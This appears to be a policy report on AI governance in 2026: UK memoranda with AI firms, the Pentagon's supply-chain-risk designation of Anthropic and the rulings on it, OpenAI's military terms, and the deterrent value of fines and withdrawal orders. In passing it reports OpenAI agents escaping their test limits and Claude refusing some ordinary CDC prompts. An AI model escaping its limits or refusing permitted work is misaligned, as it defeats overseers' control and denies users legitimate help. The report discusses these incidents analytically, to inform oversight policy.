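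In the July 2025 *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, the two sides agree to work together to understand and reduce security risks. This work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding", and it creates no right to test a model and no penalty for refusing.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the government's memorandum with OpenAI "very thin on detail" and asked for guarantees about data security. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal* noted that neither it nor a Google deal from the same month included a way to judge success.

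In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan did not identify any but mentioned projects, including an assistant that Anthropic was developing for the government's website, GOV.UK. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed dozens of vulnerabilities before releasing their models, thanks partly to AISI. The government obtained this benefit without a binding agreement. But MPs cannot use the memoranda to check whether a company is doing what it agreed to do, because they contain nothing to measure it against.

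Onwurah's committee returned to AI safety on September 4, when it wrote to Narayan for an update. The letter began with the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

The government can sign a binding contract as well as a memorandum. The contract for an assistant like the one on GOV.UK could require the supplier to give AISI access to each new version before the public uses it, and let the department suspend the service if the supplier refused. That condition would satisfy the Procurement Act's subject-matter rule because it concerns the model the department is buying. A condition giving AISI access to every model the company develops probably would not.

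## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic argued over safety terms in a contract. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to allow this, the government ordered agencies to stop using its products and designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems.

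### The two uses Anthropic excluded

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users were looser than its public terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, mostly from uncontested facts, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

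The two limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

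The word "lawful" did not satisfy Anthropic because mass surveillance can be lawful. American agencies can buy some personal data from brokers, including phone locations, that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. An AI model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals. American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons either. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, but the Pentagon wrote it and can change it.

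The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would have made little practical difference to it. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having the right to impose them.

### The deadline

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree.

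If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

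Even so, negotiations continued. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on a risk assessment by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that he thought the two sides were "very close". They did not reach a deal and were still in court in late November.

### What a designation forbids

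Hegseth used two statutes. The older, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code from global suppliers. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons, but only if the supplier poses a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system.

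The newer law, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. An agency can then refuse to contract with the supplier and can forbid its other contractors to use the supplier in their work for the agency, as the federal appeals court in Washington explained in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026). The agency normally has to hear the supplier first, but it can act at once if national security urgently requires it.

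Under both laws the head of the agency must find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

The ban applies to other companies through their own contracts. A standard clause prohibits them from using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". This plainly stops a defence contractor from building Claude into a targeting system, but it is less clear whether the contractor's accountants can use a program that runs on Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question.

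Hegseth's post went much further than either statute by prohibiting dealings that had nothing to do with the military. The government conceded in court that it had no statutory basis for this. The threat still had an effect, because a company that depends on military orders has good reason not to test the secretary's authority. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

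### The California ruling

Only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under section 4713, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one there and one in California. In the California case, it challenged the section 3252 designation and the announcements by Trump and Hegseth. Judge Lin suspended all three on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27.

She accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier. But she held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on a contract term. The department had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, a post Michael does not hold. He wrote his four-page assessment after Hegseth had announced the decision, and nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a milder measure.

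The government's account of the risk changed during the case. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no technical means to do so. By the summer the government was arguing instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version of Claude. Lin found no basis for suspecting this of Anthropic in particular, because many software suppliers could do the same.

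She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. Her best evidence of the First Amendment violation was Michael's assessment, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was "increasingly hostile" in the press.

Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. It also lost its claims against agencies that had taken no action and one claim against agencies that had taken only interim steps.

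### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On April 8, it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against interfering with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

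On September 25 the federal court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates the product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, even if its motives are good. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task the Pentagon considered lawful and necessary.

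The majority pointed out that Claude had already refused some requests from government users. In the example Lin describes, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. This example is weaker than it sounds because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned this use in a conversation with another contractor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Asking such questions is not evidence that a supplier would tamper with its product, though a commander might still worry about a supplier that asks them during a war.

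The two courts disagree about free speech but not about the statutes. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that Anthropic lacked the hostile motive section 3252 requires, because he read section 4713 as requiring none. On free speech, Katsas found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, since the department had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and kept negotiating. Hegseth's ultimatum supports him, because it demanded that Anthropic sign, not that it stop its advocacy. But a buyer would normally respond to a refusal only by ending the contract. Michael's complaints about the press, and the attempt to cut Anthropic off from unrelated customers, support Lin's view that the government also wanted to punish the company for speaking out.

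Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something similarly deceptive to "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", which appear in the same list. Otherwise, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Under the majority's reading, according to National Law Review, a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay might also count as a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

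Developers routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many safety frameworks rely on this. Under the majority's reading, an agency could treat such training as a ground for excluding the supplier. The agency would still have to show a risk to national security, so the ruling does not make safeguards unlawful. But it gives a company that sells to the military a reason to ask the department before adding a safeguard.

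On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). As of November 20 the court had not decided. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

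### What remains in force

| Government action | Whom it covers | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products | All federal agencies | The California court has blocked it |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | All companies that do business with the military | The California court has blocked it |
| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers to the department's national security systems | The California court has blocked it |
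| Section 4713 designation | The department, and contractors in their work for it | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Anthropic won on three of the four measures, but its loss on the fourth is enough to keep it out of the Pentagon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government only had to win once. In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

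The rest of the government can and does still buy from Anthropic. Around December 1, Anthropic released its Mythos 5.2 model to approved cybersecurity teams in the American public sector, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Booz Allen, a large defence contractor, had used an earlier version to review eight working systems in 12 days. Under Hegseth's original post, Booz Allen would have had to choose between using that tool and keeping its military contracts.

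Lin also cited press reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos. It is hard to see why the department would want a new model from a company it seriously expected to sabotage its systems.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI published principles on July 8 in which it wrote that its contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. The first two limits are nearly the same as the ones Anthropic lost its contract for defending.

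The wording explains much of the difference. The excerpt OpenAI released at the end of February allows the department to use its models for all lawful purposes. It limits their use in autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control, so the department could narrow that limit by relaxing its policy. Days later OpenAI added a term against using its models "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. This term is stricter than the earlier excerpt, but an analyst who collected Americans' data while looking for foreigners could say the surveillance was unintentional. xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work shortly before Anthropic's deadline.

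OpenAI has one practical advantage over Anthropic in enforcing its limits. It said it would run its models in the cloud with its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearance, so it has some chance of noticing a prohibited use. Amodei, whose competing company had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his employees. Nobody outside OpenAI and the Pentagon can check how well the filters work on classified systems.

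If OpenAI did detect a prohibited use, it could complain, block the request, end the agreement or sue, though an American court would be very unlikely to halt a military operation over a software contract. Blocking the request would be the most effective response but also the riskiest, because the D.C. Circuit has held that a supplier may be a supply chain risk if it can make a model refuse a task the department considers authorised. OpenAI's limits therefore depend largely on the department's willingness to respect them.

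### Who should decide

The department's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, and Congress can cut off its funding, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of an AI company. If every supplier could add its own conditions, a commander might have to check a dozen usage policies before acting. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic proposed that officials phone the company in real time when they needed an exception. If he is right, this arrangement would have been unworkable in combat. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

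Anthropic argued that it knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and that a supplier may decline to sell that product for a use it considers unsafe. It did not claim a right to decide how the military fights, any more than a manufacturer does by refusing to certify a helicopter for flying in ice. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier, which would have left the government free to use another company's model for any lawful purpose.

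Both arguments can be right, because the department can reject the terms and Anthropic can refuse to drop them. The government's case is much weaker when it does more than end the contract, because an elected government's authority over military operations does not obviously extend to stopping a software company from selling to a defence contractor's accountants.

Anthropic's position has a weakness too. The company could neither see nor block what the department did with Claude, which undermined the government's fear of sabotage but made the two restrictions a modest safeguard. They would have protected the public only if officials obeyed them or somebody leaked a violation.

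### What Congress has done and could do

Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss any. Lin, rather than the committees, enforced the requirement, and her ruling indicates that Congress did not ask Hegseth for more information.

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill to stop the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, for launching nuclear weapons, or for killing with an autonomous weapon without human authorisation. The Vanguard USA mentions a separate Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. OpenAI has said it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI.

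The department's main objection is that elected representatives should set the limit, and Amodei's is that the law must catch up with the technology. A statute would answer both. It would also bind every supplier, whereas Anthropic's terms restrained the department only until it preferred a different model, and a competitor could offer looser terms. If Congress prohibited a use, neither Hegseth nor a company eager for the contract could waive the prohibition.

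Officials could still break a law on military AI in secret. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American phone companies helped the National Security Agency intercept communications without the court orders that a 1978 law required. Customers sued when the programme became public, and in 2008 Congress gave the companies immunity. Such a law would need someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general with access to classified systems, to check how the Pentagon uses the models and report violations to Congress.

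## Fines, market access and the risk of losing new models

Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon's measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If the company broke its own safety framework, California could fine it at most $1 million per violation, so a company that weighs costs has much more reason to avoid measures like the Pentagon's than to avoid the fine.

### When a fine deters

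The simplest way to judge a fine is to assume that a company compares what it gains from a breach with what it expects to pay. If G is the gain, F is the fine and p is the probability that the company ends up paying it, the fine deters only if:

p × F > G

A company with a one in ten chance of paying a $100 million fine expects to lose $10 million, so it will break the rule if doing so earns it $20 million.

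A company with $50 billion in annual revenue, about OpenAI's current annualised figure, takes in roughly $95,000 a minute. The table shows the largest fine such a company could face for one breach and how long it would take to earn that amount. The dollar value of the Korean fine is from Cooley (2026).

| Law | Maximum fine | For this company | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won | $21,000 | 13 seconds |
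| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 10½ minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| Britain's cyber security bill | 4% of worldwide turnover or £17 million | $2 billion | 15 days |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million | Up to $5 billion | Up to 37 days |

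Where the table gives two figures, the higher one applies. The cyber security bill would affect AI developers only if they ran a regulated service or became a critical supplier.

Kanishka Narayan told MPs in February that that bill needed a percentage-based maximum fine because large organisations could absorb the existing flat maximum of £17 million as a "cost of doing business" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 21*, 2026). California's maximum is also flat, and much lower.

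If skipping a safety test let the company avoid the two-month delay in the earlier example about public contracts, it would gain about $417 million, or $6.8 million a day. California's fine, even if it were certain, would cancel three and a half hours of that gain.

The EU's maximum fine would deter the company from skipping the test if the chance of paying it were above 28%. At 50%, the company would expect to lose $750 million, far more than it would gain. At 10%, it would expect to lose $150 million, which is enough to deter it from skipping a test that causes a three-week delay, but not one that causes a two-month delay. At 1%, the expected fine would only cancel the gain from avoiding about two days of delay.

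These sums treat revenue as profit, which overstates the gain because running a model is expensive. They also leave out customers who sign up early and stay, which understates it. More importantly, regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. The European Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a breach and keep the fine proportionate. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, would not have covered this company's gain even if the fine had been certain.

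#### What the calculation leaves out

If a company skips tests on ten models and has a 10% chance of being caught each time, its chance of being caught at least once is about 65%. It also gains from each breach, so repetition makes the breach less attractive only if later fines are larger, as in New York, or if the first case makes the regulator look harder. One release can also involve several violations. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists unpublished documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the framework as separate grounds for a penalty in California, but the attorney general would need 417 violations to match the gain in the example.

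Damage to a company's reputation could matter more than any of these fines, but customers can react only to what they learn, and many may care more about price and performance.

Personal liability is the strongest deterrent, because a manager cannot set a prison sentence against the company's revenue. Under the Online Safety Act, named managers risk prosecution only over information requests. Italy has gone further, with criminal penalties since September 30, 2026 for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight in high-risk AI systems, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. In the British debate, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer pointed out that 27% of businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security in 2025, down from 38% in 2021, and asked whether larger fines would change boards' attitudes. Narayan said the government intended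 them to, and mentioned guidance for boards.

### Who would detect a breach

The probability of a fine depends heavily on the kind of breach. Anyone can notice a missing document. When the EU's enforcement powers began in August, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had assessed 39 public summaries of training data and found 20 others still missing (AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). It also found that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source without saying which version they had used, which outsiders could not supply themselves.

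A test result that a company leaves out of its report is much harder to find. Independent auditors might find it, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. Legislators dropped that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They therefore reduced both p and F.

The public bodies that might detect a breach have very different resources and powers:

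| Body | Resources | Power over a company |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | About $80 million a year, before a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | None |
| CAISSI (United States) | About $10 million a year | None |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff in spring 2026; 38 more announced in July | Can demand information and access; the Commission can fine or order withdrawal |
| California's attorney general | A growing in-house AI programme | Can investigate and sue |

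The estimate for AISI comes from the comparison of the two budgets in AP (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the extra £120 million. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in February his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

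Britain has put the most money into a body that cannot punish anyone. The EU's AI Office has that power but only a few dozen safety specialists.

Spending on detection achieves more where fines are large. With a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, raising the probability of detection by one percentage point adds $15 million to the company's expected fine, which is more than CAISSI's annual budget. In California, raising the probability from zero to certainty adds only $1 million.

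Regulators also have to be willing to use their powers. Spencer told MPs that regulators seemed reluctant to fine operators of critical infrastructure because a fine could destabilise a service and raise consumers' bills. They may become similarly reluctant to fine an AI company that supplies hospitals and banks.

### Orders to stop or withdraw

An order to withdraw a model stops the developer from earning income from the breach, regardless of the maximum fine. Such an order works well for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can cut off all users at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

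Such an order can also cost more than a fine. If the company with $50 billion in revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, an order covering all its models there would cost it about $27 million a day. After 55 days it would have lost more than the maximum fine.

A company may still defy the order, so the state needs a way to enforce it. South Korea's science ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety, but according to Cooley, the fine for violating a corrective order is the same 30 million won. In theory, a company could pay that from 13 seconds of revenue and continue to defy the order. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of turnover for ignoring a withdrawal request. The US Commerce Department threatened Anthropic with criminal charges.

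Regulators have reason to use these orders sparingly, because customers who did nothing wrong lose the service too. A hospital that relies on the model could suffer more from a sudden withdrawal than the developer would.

#### Models with published weights

An order cannot do much once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

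The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets others copy, change and redistribute it. That put capable reasoning models outside the control of any single American laboratory, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. An authority with power over Moonshot could still have stopped the publication during those 11 days, which is less time than California gives a developer to report most serious incidents. OpenAI, by contrast, waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 in 2019 before it published the largest version.

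Regulators keep some control over a published model if running it takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. Few organisations have that many, so a government could limit the model's use by ordering cloud companies in its territory not to host it. This would not work for the six smaller models that DeepSeek released with R1, some of which run on an ordinary computer.

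Because developers can hardly monitor a model after publishing it, the EU's code of practice encourages them to act mainly before release, through safeguards, documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). The Commission could fine a developer that skipped these steps, which might deter other developers, but the published model would remain in use.

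#### Lawsuits that seek to halt development

In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to prevent OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight, according to Mondaq. The case concerns alleged harm to children, and the state also wants limits on minors' access to ChatGPT and on how human it can appear. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, Claims Journal reported that month.

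A court order would have force because a judge can punish defiance as contempt and keep raising the fines until the company obeys, but winning one will be difficult. The nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property, which California has required of private plaintiffs under its unfair competition law since 2004. The state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight the practice. The nonprofits would then have to persuade a judge that developing a dangerous model is an unfair business practice, although no legislature has set a limit on how dangerous a model may be. Courts also normally fit an order to the harm proved, and harm to children supports limits on minors' access more readily than control over every future model.

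### The fear of losing access

On December 5, 2026, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, suggested that AI developers must allow independent testing of their models. The next day the BBC asked the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, whether the law could force them to. He answered that Britain could then lose access to models made abroad, which would be "counterproductive" when so much depends on competition between the United States and China. He said that having "no one to regulate" is as bad as having all the companies and no rules (remarks reported by Nation.Cymru). He also said that the United States would have to take part in any global pause (LBC, *UK 'cannot put the brakes on AI' using domestic legislation*).

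Britain could lose both the public's and businesses' ability to buy new models and AISI's ability to test them before release. In an August interview, Narayan said that AISI had early access to almost every Western frontier model and that only the United States had the same, according to CNA's *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*. He was more open to a law in that interview than Reynolds, and said the government would consider regulation if it became a better way to protect the public.

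A developer that disliked a testing law could most easily retaliate by ending its voluntary cooperation with AISI, since that cooperation earns it no revenue. But if the law made testing a condition of selling in Britain, the developer would have to accept the tests or give up its British customers. Reynolds's warning therefore depends on whether companies would leave the British market, or at least delay releasing new models there.

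Britain would find it hard to replace the models it lost. It hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to researchers at the University of Oxford. In August the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent study of what losing frontier models would cost, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026). The American order against Anthropic prompted the study, not any proposed British law.

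#### What the record of delayed releases shows

The best evidence on whether regulation keeps models away comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The paper covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and counts a release as delayed if it came later than in the United States. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain.

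That comes to 68 cases, apparently counting a model twice if it was late in both places. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as too little computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than those limited to text. Meta held back the most, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in Britain.

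Smith, who objected to the British clause on AI agents, cited the 7% and 11% as evidence that regulation was already delaying British access. The figures support that claim, but they are little guide to the effect of safety testing, because neither Britain nor the EU required independent testing before release during the eight years studied. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

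Data protection law may also be a poor guide to how companies would react to a testing law. A company that trained a model on personal data without a valid legal basis may have to change the training data or keep the model out of Europe. A safety test normally doesn't require changes to the model unless it reveals a serious problem. A company can also show the same test results to several governments.

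The percentages overstate how serious the delays were. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though developers there could build on the model from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either place. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is.

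The study has limits that favour neither side. All four companies are American. The researchers had to infer motives from public sources, and a company whose product was not ready may prefer to blame a regulator. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, still told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that policymakers should take possible delays into account when they design AI rules. Releases in the EU over the next few years will better test Reynolds's claim, because the Commission can now punish developers there.

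#### Market size and joint action

Suppose the company with $50 billion in revenue earns 4% of it, or $2 billion, in Britain. If British tests cost $20 million per model and the company released five models a year, it would spend $100 million a year to keep $2 billion in sales, so it would probably stay.

The company might well delay a new model's release in Britain, though. Holding the model back everywhere for two months costs it $417 million, but holding it back only in Britain costs about $17 million. If the British tests took two months, the company would do better to launch elsewhere first. Such a delay is more plausible than the complete loss of access in Reynolds's warning. AISI could avoid the delay by testing before the American launch, as it often does now, but only if the company hands over the model in time.

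Very large fines could also backfire in a medium-sized market. A fine of 4% of worldwide turnover would equal a year of this company's British revenue, and one of 10% would equal two and a half years. If the company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, the Commission's 3% fine would equal less than two months of its sales there. A company that thought a British fine that large was likely could reasonably leave the British market. The power to withdraw a model may therefore be more useful to Britain than the highest possible fine.

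Governments can change these sums by acting together. The think tank CFG recommends that the EU form a coalition with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, and promote its code of practice as a global baseline for safety. Together, these economies produce roughly a third of the world's output. If they also provided a third of the company's revenue and accepted the same tests, a two-month delay in all of them would cost the company about $140 million, which would give it a strong reason to finish the tests before launching anywhere.

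Ritchie, a Labour supporter who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Britain should not wait for such a coalition. Even if a regulator never blocked a model, having the power to do so would strengthen Britain's position with companies and other governments. A British law would also give ministers something to offer in negotiations and evidence about what works. Ritchie proposes starting with the promises companies made in Seoul, because they could hardly call their own promises unreasonable.

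The coalition's market would not give it power over the American government. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, reports that in September the White House got companies to withhold models from AISI just by asking, and that it relented after lobbying by Narayan. Trump wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

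Ritchie also answers a harder argument for keeping access in all circumstances. If an American model helped someone start a pandemic, the virus would reach Britain even if Britain had banned the model, and British scientists would lack a tool that might help find a cure. Ritchie sees some merit in this, but thinks access would not help much where attack is easier than defence, as it probably is with engineered viruses. The argument also does not apply to harms that depend on British users having the model. If a chatbot is too easily drawn into sexual conversations with children, Britain can protect children by keeping it off the market, even if the United States allows it.
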